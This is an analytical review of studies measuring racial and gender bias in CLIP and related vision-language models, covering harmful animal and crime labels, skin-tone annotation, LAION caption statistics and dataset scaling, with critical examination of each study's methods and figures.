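Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that multilingual versions of CLIP strengthen stereotypes, especially in languages with little training data. The same rates could also arise because the models have learned those languages poorly. If a model has barely learned the Xhosa words for "man" and "thief", its choice between them will be partly arbitrary, and many faces will get a harmful label. Some labels may also be mistranslated, because the researchers used a language model to translate them and checked only a few. People given a harmful label have the same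 reason to object either way, but if poor learning is the cause, the remedy is better training in the language rather than removing a stereotype.

These rates combine all races, so they can't show which group got the most harmful labels. The paper also measures the gaps between groups, but its figures conflict. The gender gap in NLLB-CLIP's crime labels in English is 2.58 in the text and 0.07 in the tables.

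### Pointing at people in 2026

In the newest related study, *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested SteerViT, a different kind of model from CLIP. It takes an image and a phrase such as "the red car" and highlights the matching part of the image. They showed it grids of four people of different races and asked it to find things that weren't in the image. A fair model would choose each person equally often.

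In generated pictures that differed only in race, SteerViT highlighted the Black person 12.8 percentage points more often for "the monkey" than for "the dog". It highlighted the Black person 9.2 points more often for crime words than for the names of occupations, although the confidence interval is wide, from 1.1 to 17.2. Comparing two sets of words cancels out any general tendency to highlight Black people, and no race labels compete with the crime words.

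The effects were smaller in real photographs. In 1,026 pictures of a Black person with someone of another race, the gap was 2.6 points for crime words compared with occupations, and 2.3 points for non-human words compared with "the dog".

Like CLIP in a forced choice, SteerViT has no "no match" option. It highlights something even if the user asks for a pizza and the picture contains only people.

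The main version of SteerViT doesn't use CLIP, but two other versions use the image encoders of SigLIP and SigLIP 2. In those, the gap for crime words was about half as large, at 4.5 and 4.3 points. Azizi and colleagues traced the gap to the layers that connect the text to the image encoder. SteerViT's developers trained those layers separately, so the result doesn't show that SigLIP 2 itself links Black people with crime. Four other models that locate things from a description, including Meta's SAM 3, showed no such gap for crime words.

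None of these studies ran OpenAI's 21 labels on SigLIP 2 or MetaCLIP 2, the encoders that performed best in recent comparisons, so there are no comparable rates for them. The studies group people by race, not skin colour. Testing whether darker skin itself makes animal labels more likely requires images with skin-tone ratings. Researchers have run such a test on videos.

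## Are people with darker skin more likely to be given animal labels?

The CLIP models tested on this question were more likely to give animal labels to people with darker skin. Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested three CLIP models and a related model, BLIP-2, on faces cut from tens of thousands of videos in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*. They concluded that the models were 4 to 7 times more likely to "harmfully classify" people with darker skin. Of the 20 labels the researchers counted as harmful, 18 are monkeys and apes. All four models gave these labels more often to people with darker skin, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure. The size of the difference is uncertain because the scoring rule could count a picture as harmfully classified even when its two best labels were "face" and "people".

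### Videos recorded for testing

Most collections of face photographs come from the web, and the people in them never agreed to take part. Meta instead paid people to record videos for testing AI systems. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes the first collection, Casual Conversations, which has 3,011 adults from five US cities, with about 15 one-minute videos each. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, which has 5,567 people from Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Vietnam, the Philippines and the United States, with almost five videos each. The participants stated their own age and gender, but neither collection has race labels.

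Annotators supplied the skin tone labels, although the 2024 study sometimes lists skin tone among the labels that participants supplied. For the first collection, eight annotators looked at frames from each person's videos and chose one of the six Fitzpatrick types. Each person received the type with the most votes, and votes marked as uncertain counted half. For the second collection, annotators used both the Fitzpatrick scale and the ten-step Monk scale.

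Outside ratings make sense here because CLIP labels people from their pictures alone. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) explains that self-reports suit questions about how a model treats its users' identities, while outside ratings suit questions about how people look in pictures.

### What the Fitzpatrick scale measures

The Fitzpatrick scale began in 1975 as a way to choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disorders. It had four types, all for white skin, until types V and VI were added in 1988. A person's type depends on how easily their skin burns and tans, from type I (always burns, never tans) to type VI (never burns). Three of the six types cover white skin, two cover brown skin and only one covers black skin, as the 2021 paper on Casual Conversations acknowledges. Type VI, the group with the highest rate of harmful labels, therefore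 combines many shades.

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, compared the Fitzpatrick scale with direct measurements. They held a colour meter against the cheeks of 345 people who identified as Black or White, and asked each person about burning and tanning. Fitzpatrick type explained 48% of the variation in skin lightness, while self-identified race explained 72%. They advise against using the scale to evaluate computer vision.

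That result is about self-reported skin types, so it doesn't show how accurate Meta's annotators were. Howard and colleagues also measured the lightness of people's faces in photographs, which is more relevant to the annotators' task. The photographs of each person were taken in one building, with different cameras and on different days. On average, a person's lightest and darkest photographs were 38 or 39 units apart, three times the difference between the averages for Black and White people. Judging skin tone from a single ordinary photograph is therefore very unreliable. Meta's annotators had several videos of each person, which should have helped.

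Some researchers have moved to the Monk scale, which has more steps for dark skin. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) used it for *FACET*, a collection of 32,000 labelled pictures. For each person pictured, they asked three annotators to each choose a range of at least two neighbouring steps.

### The list of harmful labels

Hazirbas and colleagues took their idea of a harmful label from Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*. Goyal and colleagues wanted a test that would work for any image model, including models that can't process text. They sorted labels from ImageNet into three main types:

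- human, such as "face" and "people"
- non-human, such as "gorilla", "ape", "swine", "rat" and "snake"
- crime, which contains only "prison"

Labels like "beard" and "makeup" went into a separate "possibly human" type, because they may correctly describe something in the picture. Filtering offensive words out of ImageNet wouldn't remove "gorilla", which is harmful only when a model applies it to a person.

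Goyal and colleagues counted a picture as harmfully labelled if at least one of the model's top five labels was harmful and had a confidence of at least 10%. They tested models on about 3,000 faces from the first Casual Conversations collection, which they divided into lighter skin (types I to III) and darker skin (types IV to VI). Models trained on labels or Instagram hashtags gave more harmful labels, and showed larger differences between groups, than models trained on images alone. On a second set, made up of everyday pictures, the models trained on Instagram tended to give the most harmful labels, whether or not they had learned from hashtags. None of these was a CLIP model. But CLIP learns from captions, which are closer to hashtags than to no text at all, so the results on faces suggest that CLIP would give some harmful labels too.

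Hazirbas and colleagues changed the list of labels and the rule. They cropped the face from each video, which gave 26,358 pictures from the second collection, and compared each picture with 1,002 labels. The labels were the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet test, which are mostly objects and animals, plus "people" and "face". They put each label into 80 different sentences, as OpenAI did in its ImageNet tests.

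They marked 20 labels as harmful: 18 primates, including "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "titi" and "proboscis monkey", plus "pig" and "cockroach". There were no crime labels. "Cockroach" isn't in Goyal and colleagues' published list, but it was among the harmful labels that CLIP's ViT-L/14 model gave most often, after primates and "pig". A picture counted as harmfully labelled if at least three of its five highest-scoring labels were among the 20, however low the model's confidence in them.

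### How large is the difference?

In a summary with the same title as the study, Hazirbas (2025) gives the following rates for the second collection. The ratios and gaps are calculated from these rates.

| Models | Darkest skin (type VI) | Lighter skin | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 72.9% | 21.6% | 3.4 | 51 points |
| BLIP-2 | 44.5% | 6.7% | 6.6 | 38 points |

The "4 to 7 times" comes from rounding the two ratios up. The text doesn't list the models included in the average, but the charts show CLIP's ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and BLIP-2. If the average covers all four equally, the three CLIP models averaged about 82% for the darkest skin and 27% for lighter skin, a ratio of 3.1 and a gap of 56 points. Hazirbas also describes BLIP-2's disparity as more than twice CLIP's, which fits a CLIP ratio of 3.1 slightly better than one of 3.4. So "about three times" is probably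 more accurate for CLIP than "four times".

An earlier version of the paper gave the range as 4 to 13 times. The 13 was for BLIP-2, but it is unreliable because the rates printed beside it, 44% and 6.5%, have a ratio of 6.8.

The ratio and the gap lead to opposite conclusions about BLIP-2, a 2023 model that was also trained to write captions. It looks about twice as biased as CLIP by ratio, but less biased by gap. Hazirbas and colleagues rely on the ratio to argue that progress on standard tests doesn't reduce such disparities. BLIP-2 scored higher than CLIP on Flickr30k, a test of matching images with captions (94.9% compared with 88%), but its ratio was worse.

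That argument is weaker than it sounds. A person with the darkest skin type had a 44.5% chance of getting a harmful label from BLIP-2 and probably about an 82% chance from CLIP. Most people in that position would prefer BLIP-2, whatever its ratio. The ratio also changes if one counts the people who avoided a harmful label instead of those who got one. On average across the models, people with lighter skin were 2.9 times as likely to avoid one as people with darker skin, but only 1.7 times as likely with BLIP-2.

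A simple model removes most of the conflict. Suppose every face has a score for how well it fits the harmful labels, the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and a face counts as harmfully labelled when its score passes a threshold. The average rates in the table then imply that the centres of the two curves are 1.4 standard deviations apart. BLIP-2's rates imply the same distance, and the estimated rates for CLIP alone imply about 1.6. On this reading, BLIP-2 gives harmful labels less readily to both groups but separates darker from lighter skin almost as much as CLIP does. The data therefore give little evidence that BLIP-2 is worse than CLIP, and only slight evidence that it is better.

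### Two human labels and eighteen primates

The rates are high for everyone. Hazirbas and colleagues used ViT-B/16, and more than one in five lighter-skinned faces counted as harmfully labelled. In an earlier test with 14 labels for people, the same model gave a non-human label to only 0.2% of Black faces.

The main reason is probably the scoring rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP labels a picture of a person "face" with a probability of 60%, "people" with 30%, and "macaque", "gibbon" and "titi" with 1% each. CLIP has correctly and confidently recognised a person, but three of the top five labels are primates, so the picture counts as harmfully labelled. It would not count under Goyal and colleagues' rule, because none of the primate labels reaches 10%.

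The list has only two plainly human labels, so matching both isn't enough for a face to avoid a harmful result. At least one more harmless label, such as "lipstick" or "sunglasses", must also reach the top five. The 18 primate labels have related meanings, so a face that is fairly close to one is likely to be close to several, and these can easily fill the remaining places.

The study therefore doesn't show that CLIP classifies 73% of dark-skinned people as animals. In many of those cases, the best label may have been "face" or "people". The published appendix includes charts that use only the best label, broken down by gender, age and both skin-tone scales. That is a fairer test, because a human label only has to rank first, and it is closer to how people use a classifier. But the study's text doesn't discuss those results, and the "4 to 7 times" figure doesn't come from them.

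These problems affect the comparison between groups less than they affect the rates. Every face was tested with the same 1,002 labels and the same rule, so something about the pictures must have made CLIP rank the primate labels higher for people with darker skin. The cause may not be a strong link between dark skin and primates, though. If CLIP links lighter faces more readily with products such as lipstick, those faces will more often have the third harmless label they need. Part of the difference would then come from how CLIP links faces with objects.

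A stricter rule would also change the ratio and the gap, even if CLIP's similarities stayed the same. The table shows both at different thresholds, with the two bell curves from the average rates kept 1.4 standard deviations apart.

| Rule | Lighter skin | Darkest skin | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 21.6% | 72.9% | 3.4 | 51 points |
| Stricter | 1% | 18% | 18 | 17 points |
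| Very strict | 0.1% | 4.5% | 45 | 4 points |

The last two rows are calculated rather than measured, and real scores may not follow bell curves so far from the centre. They show why the "4 to 7 times" ratio can't be assumed to hold for another list of labels. If a list makes animal labels rare, the ratio could be much larger even though very few people of any skin tone would be affected.

### Gender and age point both ways

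The models showed the same pattern for skin tone but not for gender. CLIP's ViT-B/32 gave harmful labels to 57.5% of cisgender women and 27.5% of cisgender men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of the women and 45.7% of the men. The CLIP models also tended to give more harmful labels to middle-aged and older adults than to younger ones, while BLIP-2 did the opposite.

The reversals make the result for skin tone more convincing, because they show that the models can respond differently to the same pictures. Since all four agree on skin tone, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one model's training. The agreement could still come from something the tests shared, such as the lighting in the videos or the choice of labels.

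The gender figures also deserve some caution because they changed a good deal between versions of the paper. With ViT-B/32, the earlier version gave 51.3% for women and 37.3% for men, a gap of 14 points, which grew to 30 in the later version. The average rates for skin tone changed little, from 76.0% and 22.5% to 72.9% and 21.6%.

### Why do masks reduce harmful labels?

Participants in the second collection reported what they were wearing, and every model gave far fewer harmful labels to faces with masks. Eyewear, beards and moustaches also reduced the rate considerably. Hazirbas and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on the mouth and nose when they match a face to a harmful label.

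Another possible explanation is the list of labels. ImageNet has classes for masks and sunglasses, so a covered face may gain the third harmless label that an uncovered face lacks. Adding the label "child" had a similar effect in OpenAI's test. ImageNet has no class for beards, so the researchers' explanation may be right for beards even if it is wrong for masks. Covering the mouth and nose with a plain grey patch would help test the two explanations, because it would hide the features without adding an object that has its own label.

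### Confidence in the harmful labels

Hazirbas and colleagues also weighted each harmful result by the model's confidence, measured as the mean softmax probability of its top five labels. A picture with uncertain labels therefore adds little to a group's score.

The unweighted rates did not consistently rise or fall with the size of the CLIP model. After weighting, the larger CLIP models scored higher for every gender, age group and skin tone. Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more confident in their harmful labels and that scaling up can make the problem worse. BLIP-2 had lower weighted scores than every CLIP model, and the researchers regard this as appropriate caution.

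Neither conclusion is very certain. Larger models may simply be more confident in all their labels, and the study doesn't compare confidence in harmful and harmless ones. If the mean covers all five labels, as the description suggests, high confidence in the label "face" would increase the weight of a picture that counts as harmful. BLIP-2's softmax probabilities could also be lower than CLIP's merely because its similarity scores are closer together.

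### Skin, lighting and cameras

A dim video makes a face look darker and might also make it resemble a photograph of a dark-furred animal. If people with darker skin more often appeared in dim or blurred videos, video quality could explain part of the difference. Country could matter too, because the participants come from seven countries, and their phones, rooms and daylight may vary along with skin tone. The study breaks down its results one attribute at a time, so it doesn't compare darker and lighter skin within one country or among videos of similar quality.

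Hazirbas and colleagues address this by looking at people who received harmful labels in all their videos. They found 245, or 4.4% of the 5,566 people in the analysis. The earlier version of the paper gave 1,097, or nearly 20%. One badly lit recording can't fully explain these people's labels. But someone who records five videos may well make them all on the same phone and in the same room, so consistent labels don't rule out lighting as a cause.

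Only 4.4% of people got a harmful label in every video, which also suggests that the labels change a lot from video to video. With ViT-B/32, the harmful rate was 27.5% even for men, the gender with the lower rate, so most harmful labels must go to people who don't get one in another video. A person's skin hardly changes between recordings, so pose, expression, light or the camera must often determine whether they get a harmful label.

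Errors in the skin-tone labels could make the measured difference between groups too small or too large. Random mistakes by annotators would mix the groups and shrink the difference. If dim light makes annotators choose a darker skin type and also makes CLIP choose a primate label, the difference grows. The first Casual Conversations collection marks which videos are dimly lit and often has both dim and bright videos of the same person, so comparing them would directly test how much lighting alone changes the labels. The 2024 study includes results for this collection but doesn't separate dim videos from bright ones.

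Even perfect lighting wouldn't settle whether the cause is skin colour, because hair and facial features may vary along with it. Adding race labels might not be enough to separate them. Howard and colleagues simulated face recognition scores that depended on skin lightness but not on race, then searched for the best statistical explanation 1,000 times. When they used lightness measured with the colour meter, the explanation wrongly included race in 16.5% of runs. When they used lightness estimated from uncontrolled photographs, it included race in 99.6% of runs and lightness in only 29.2%. When researchers measure skin tone poorly, race can appear to explain an effect that comes from skin tone. Changing only the skin colour in a picture and running CLIP again would avoid this problem.

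### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published the same test on newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 or MetaCLIP 2, and Hazirbas's 2025 summary adds no models to the original four. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) covers newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4-multimodal, and compares them across the ten Monk skin tones. But it measures how likely a model is to answer "Yes" to questions such as whether the person in the picture is polite. A model could be equally likely to answer "Yes" for every skin tone and still rank primate labels higher for darker faces, so these results don't show whether newer models are more likely to give animal labels to people with darker skin.

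## Where do the associations come from, and does more training data strengthen them?

CLIP models normally learn about people only from their training pictures and captions, so the captions are the obvious place to look for the source of their associations. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled nearly 200 million people in a public training set. They found that Black and Middle Eastern people appear with crime-related words more often than expected from their numbers. How often a word appears with pictures of men and of women explains well over half the variation in CLIP's gender associations, but the same test for race was inconclusive.

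More training data has no consistent effect on these associations. When the training set grew from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs, the share of Black men whom one large model labelled "criminal" rose from 14% to 77%, but it fell in smaller models.

### Labelling 200 million people

OpenAI has not released CLIP's original training data, so researchers who want to trace an association to its source mostly study the LAION datasets. One of these, LAION-400M, contains about 400 million image-text pairs but no information about who is in the pictures.

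Girrbach and colleagues labelled people's gender and race automatically. A detection program drew a box around each person, and the team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images. Three multimodal language models then labelled gender in a sample of 3 million boxes and race in a sample of 7 million. The team trained two classifiers, mainly on examples where all three models agreed, and used them to label everyone else.

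Two people checked 648 of the images. Their agreement with the classifier on race averaged 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.65, so the classifier's race labels are about as reliable as a second person's, which isn't very reliable. White, Latino and Middle Eastern were among the labels that people and the classifier most often confused. The gender labels were better, and the classifier never mistook a man for a woman or a woman for a man in this check.

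About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, roughly four times the share that show Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no race label because too little of the person is visible.

### Who appears with crime words?

The team searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and calculated, for each group,

change = (share of images with a crime word / share of all images) − 1

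leaving out images in which the group was mixed or unclear.

| Group | Change |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people appear with crime words about three times as often as expected, and men of all races together are over-represented by 57%. Both figures are relative. White people make up over half of the people with a race label, so they probably still appear in more of the crime-word images than any other group.

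For CLIP, the relative figure matters more than the raw count, because training compares each caption with the others in its batch. In theory, a perfectly trained model satisfies

scale × cos(image, text) = ln [P(image, text) / (P(image) × P(text))] + constant

where the fraction is how much more often the image and the text go together than they would by chance. If a kind of face appears with a word three times as often as expected, the right-hand side rises by ln 3, or about 1.1. At a scale of 100, that is a difference of only 0.011 in cosine similarity, but in a forced choice it triples the odds of that word against a neutral one. Real models only approximate this formula.

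A crime word in a caption doesn't mean that the person in the picture committed a crime. The person could be a victim, a police officer, a lawyer or an actor. CLIP receives only the picture and its caption, so a news photograph of a family mourning after a terrorist attack would still link their faces to the word "terrorist".

The pattern in the data resembles the links that Hamidieh and colleagues found in OpenCLIP between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist" and between Black faces and "felon". OpenCLIP was trained on the larger LAION set, so the match is only suggestive. The figure for White people also fits the view that they received crime labels at a high rate in some forced choices because the competing labels were weak, not because they were strongly linked with crime.

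Girrbach and colleagues also used a program to rate the emotional tone of the captions. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% of those with men were negative, compared with 21% of those with women. By race, the share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%. These results give little support to the idea that CLIP generally ties women to negative words and men to positive ones, although single words such as "bossy" can still go against the trend.

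The team also looked for topics that were unusually common for each combination of race and gender. These included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, basketball and "assault/injury" for Black men, and pregnancy and flowers for White women. The topics come from new captions that a multimodal language model wrote for each person, so they describe what the pictures seem to show rather than the text that CLIP learned from.

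### How much of CLIP's bias do the captions predict?

To compare gender bias in the data with gender bias in the model, Girrbach and colleagues used 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that each occur at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the images that show only men or only women and have the word in their captions. The share of these images that show women is the word's gender bias in the data. They then measured the word's gender bias in a CLIP model trained on the same data, using the same kind of association score as Hamidieh and colleagues.

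The two measures correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test pictures. A linear fit predicting model bias from data bias explained 71% of the variation when the test pictures came from LAION, and 57% and 64% with two other collections. The results were similar across 12 CLIP models. The relationship was weaker for the words in So-B-IT, many of which are adjectives that often describe things other than people.

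This is good evidence that CLIP learns much of its gender bias directly from which words accompany which gender. It doesn't show whether CLIP exaggerates that bias, because the straight line would still fit perfectly if a model doubled every difference in its data. The unexplained part could come from errors in the labels or from indirect links, such as when a word often occurs near another word that leans towards one gender. Allowing for a curved relationship improved the prediction by only one to three percentage points.

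The team couldn't draw a conclusion about race, because too few captions combine the words with pictures of people who aren't White. Their finding that the data predict 60–70% of the bias therefore applies only to gender. Black and Middle Eastern people are over-represented in images captioned with crime words. This is a likely cause of the corresponding associations in CLIP, but how much it explains is unknown.

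Hamidieh and colleagues made a simpler count in the same dataset. For seven occupations, they collected captions that contained the occupation's name and at least one gendered pronoun. The pronouns were female in 72% of cases for "maid", 69% for "nurse", 66% for "housekeeper", 44% for "assistant", 33% for "farmer", 32% for "porter" and 26% for "CEO". They chose these words because CLIP showed gender stereotypes for them, so the list isn't a fair sample of occupations. A pronoun in a caption may also refer to someone other than the nurse or the CEO. The 69% for "nurse" can't be compared with the share of women among CLIP's best matches for the word, because taking only the best matches magnifies small differences.

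### From 400 million pairs to 2 billion

If the associations come from captions, a larger set of captions would not necessarily strengthen them. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, which has 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs. A hate-speech detector flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million captions from the smaller set and 0.344% of 12.8 million from the larger set as hateful, targeted or aggressive. The rate was 15% higher in the larger set, but the difference was fewer than 5 captions in every 10,000.

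They then tested models on the Chicago Face Database, which contains portraits of 597 people (197 Black, 183 White, 109 Asian and 108 Latino) who selected their own race and gender from fixed options. In the portraits used for the test, everyone has a neutral expression, wears the same grey T-shirt and sits in front of a plain white background. This removes many of the differences in clothing, lighting and expression that complicate tests on FairFace.

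Each model matched every portrait to one of eight labels. Seven were the animal and crime labels from OpenAI's test, and the eighth was "human being". All three models in the table are ViT-L/14.

| Training data | "Human being", everyone | "Criminal", Black men | "Criminal", Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
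| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

The model trained on the larger LAION dataset labelled Black men "criminal" more than five times as often as the model trained on the smaller one, and Black women almost twice as often. Birhane and colleagues conclude that larger datasets make such stereotypes worse.

### Smaller models change in the opposite direction

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 14 models, including the smaller ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. The table shows how often models trained on 400 million pairs and models trained on 2 billion labelled each group "criminal".

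| Faces | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99% → 80% | 89% → 49% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 98% → 51% | 84% → 38% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 89% → 33% | 63% → 27% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 89% → 10% | 42% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 81% → 8% | 44% → 33% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 16% → 1% | 21% → 14% | 4% → 39% |
| White women | 9% → 1% | 13% → 21% | 2% → 23% |
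| Asian women | 11% → 0% | 7% → 2% | 0% → 7% |

(The starting rate for Black men in ViT-L/14 is 12% here and 14% in the earlier paper, probably because the later figures average two versions of the model.)

The rate rose for every group in ViT-L/14, but in the two smaller designs it fell for every group except White women in ViT-B/16. The increases for Black and Latino men in ViT-L/14, listed as 65% and 69% in the paper's summary, are percentage points.

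Black men had a higher rate of "criminal" than other men, and Black women had a higher rate than other women, in all six columns of results, regardless of the size of the model or the dataset. This test included no race labels as alternatives to the crime labels, so it is better evidence of a link between Black people and the word "criminal" than the forced choices in which White faces often had the highest rate.

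The larger dataset clearly changed how readily the models chose "criminal", but it is less clear whether it widened the gap between races. In ViT-B/32, the rate fell for both Black and White men, while the gap between them grew from 10 to 46 points. The gap was small at first because the model trained on the smaller dataset labelled almost all the men in both groups "criminal". If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, as in the earlier calculation for skin tone, the centres of the curves for Black and White men are about 1.3 standard deviations apart with either dataset. The distance shrinks from 0.9 to 0.6 in ViT-B/16 and grows from 0.2 to 0.5 in ViT-L/14, but with only 93 men in each group, changes of that size could be chance.

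### What did "criminal" replace?

A face that gains the label "criminal" must lose another label. Birhane and colleagues also report, in percentage points, how the frequency of each label changed in ViT-L/14 as the dataset grew.

| Faces | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" | "Human being" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +63 | −65 | +1 |
| Latino men | +69 | −75 | +6 |
| White men | +54 | −52 | −2 |
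| Asian men | +29 | −79 | +50 |
| Black women | +20 | −5 | −15 |
| Latina women | +36 | +5 | −41 |
| White women | +21 | +34 | −56 |
| Asian women | +7 | −18 | +11 |

For Black men, "criminal" almost exactly replaced "suspicious person", so the share given a crime-related label hardly changed and may have fallen slightly. "Criminal" is arguably the worse label, but both counted as crime-related in OpenAI's test. Overall, crime-related labels became much more common for White and Latina women, somewhat more common for Black women, and much less common for Asian men.

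The best-known figure, the rise from 14% to 77%, is real, but it therefore doesn't show that the larger dataset made the model connect Black men with crime in general five times as often. In the 2023 paper, Birhane and colleagues described a shift from "human being" to "criminal", especially for Black people. The later figures support this for Black women but not for Black men.

The 2024 paper also reports that animal labels became rarer with more data, but these labels were close to zero in every model, and the recorded decreases were only one or two percentage points for a few groups in ViT-B/32. Animal labels also almost disappeared in other tests after 2021.

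### Is dataset size the cause?

Several of the 14 models are the same model saved at two stages of training, after 31 and 32 passes through the data, so the 14 models come from at most nine separate training runs. Only two of those runs are for ViT-L/14, one for each dataset. One run per dataset can't show how much the result would vary if someone trained the same model on the same data again.

The two datasets differ in filtering as well as size. LAION's creators used an OpenAI CLIP model to remove images whose captions didn't fit, and they lowered the required similarity from 0.30 for the smaller set to 0.28 for the larger, which may therefore contain more loosely related captions. The amount of training also differed. The ViT-L/14 model for the smaller set saw about 13 billion examples, counting repeats, while the model for the larger set saw 32 billion, with a batch size of about 82,000,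 judging by its file name. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that batch size and the number of passes probably influenced the results.

The label "human being" may also fit ordinary portraits badly, because people rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being". Even the best of the three models in the 2023 test chose it for fewer than one face in five. If the list had included "man", "woman" or "person", many of the crime labels might have disappeared, as many labels given to young children did when OpenAI added "child". Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that changing the labels, the sentence around them or the model could reverse the results. They defend their choices as standard, taken from OpenAI's test and the example code for the open models.

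The style of the portraits may encourage crime labels. They show people looking straight at the camera without smiling, in front of a blank wall, as in police photographs. If many police photographs in LAION have captions about arrests, CLIP could associate this style with crime. This would help explain why the large model called even 61% of White men "criminal". It could also explain part of the increase, if the larger dataset contains more police photographs or if the model learned to recognise them better. It is a poor explanation for the differences between races, because all the portraits have the same style. Placing the same faces in ordinary clothes and surroundings would test the idea.

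Facial features may also contribute to these associations. In preliminary checks, Birhane and colleagues found that the association with crime correlated highly with measurements such as the ratio of face width to height. They warn that such models could revive physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from the face.

Together, these problems mean the experiments don't show that adding data raised the rate of crime labels. They do show that two CLIP models with the same design can assign crime labels at very different rates when their training differs, and that a larger dataset doesn't guarantee a low rate.

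### What predicts bias across 131 models?

Comparing many more models gives a better chance of separating the effect of the training data's size from that of its content. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The models have between 102 million and 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Each test is a version of the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how strongly two groups are linked to pleasant rather than unpleasant things and expresses the difference as an effect size.

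The 26 tests cover race, gender and age, as well as flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons, but none measures crime labels. Some compare images with images or words with words, and others compare images with words.

Ghate and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a model changes these effect sizes. The family of datasets a model was trained on made a significant difference, but dataset size, model size and model design did not. This contradicts an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models, which found less bias with larger datasets. However, dataset families tend to come in particular sizes, so a regression can't easily separate the effects of family and size completely.

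The baseline was CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs whose creators replaced people's names with the word "person". Compared with models trained on it, those trained on LAION had effect sizes 0.33 higher on average, and those trained on OpenAI's data 0.35 higher. The largest difference was 0.61, for DFN, whose developers trained a neural network to select high-quality pairs for the dataset. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data for quality tends to increase bias, probably because nobody checks how the filter treats different groups.

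That conclusion needs caution because the regression combines all 26 tests. A dataset that strengthens a model's association of flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness will also appear more "biased". The flower and insect tests had the strongest correlations with general performance, from 0.44 to 0.82. For race, only the comparison of images with images had a significant correlation, at 0.35. Better data may partly be strengthening all common associations, including harmless ones. The evidence against filtering also depends heavily on DFN, since the figure for DataComp (0.36) is almost the same as for LAION.

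The tests closest to CLIP's judgements of faces match photographs of people with words. In these tests, Black faces were on average closer to pleasant words than White faces were, the reverse of the usual human bias. Tests that compared images only with images, or words only with words, showed the usual bias. An overall score for a model's racial bias can therefore hide opposite results.

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares SigLIP models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion examples. The larger dataset did not reduce the association between gender and occupation, but differences in performance between groups became smaller. More data can evidently help a model recognise under-represented people and things without weakening its stereotypes. The finding about stereotypes concerns gender and does not show how more data affects crime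 labels for different races.

### Neurons and attention heads

Researchers can also look for the source of an association in the parts of the model that carry it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in RN50x4, an early CLIP model with an older type of image encoder. A neuron is one unit of the network, which produces a high or low number depending on the picture. They identified the photographs in a large collection that made a neuron respond most strongly, and used a computer to generate images that raised its response as far as possible.

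Many neurons in CLIP responded to an idea in several forms. One responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the research, also describes a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. A "Middle East" neuron was associated with terrorism, and an "immigration" neuron responded to Latin America.

The gorilla neuron suggests how a photograph of a Black person could get an animal label. If the text "gorilla" fits images that activate this neuron, a dark-skinned face that activates it will fit the text better too. But OpenAI's summary doesn't report how much the neuron affects the labels people receive, and the high rate of animal labels in OpenAI's test came from a different model. It's also unclear from the neuron alone whether the model learned the association from racist captions, from a crude visual similarity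 such as dark colouring, or from both. Birhane and colleagues found dehumanising depictions of Black people in LAION and print examples with "gorilla" in the caption, but they don't measure how common these are.

Later work has moved from neurons to attention heads, the parts of a Vision Transformer that combine information from different areas of a picture. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) reports that removing the influence of certain heads made CLIP's results on FairFace more even across both race and gender. The models' performance also depended most on these heads. The result shows that the heads contribute to the unevenness, but not that they specifically encode stereotypes, because losing useful information could also make the results more even. A model with no useful information would match faces to words at random, without favouring any group.

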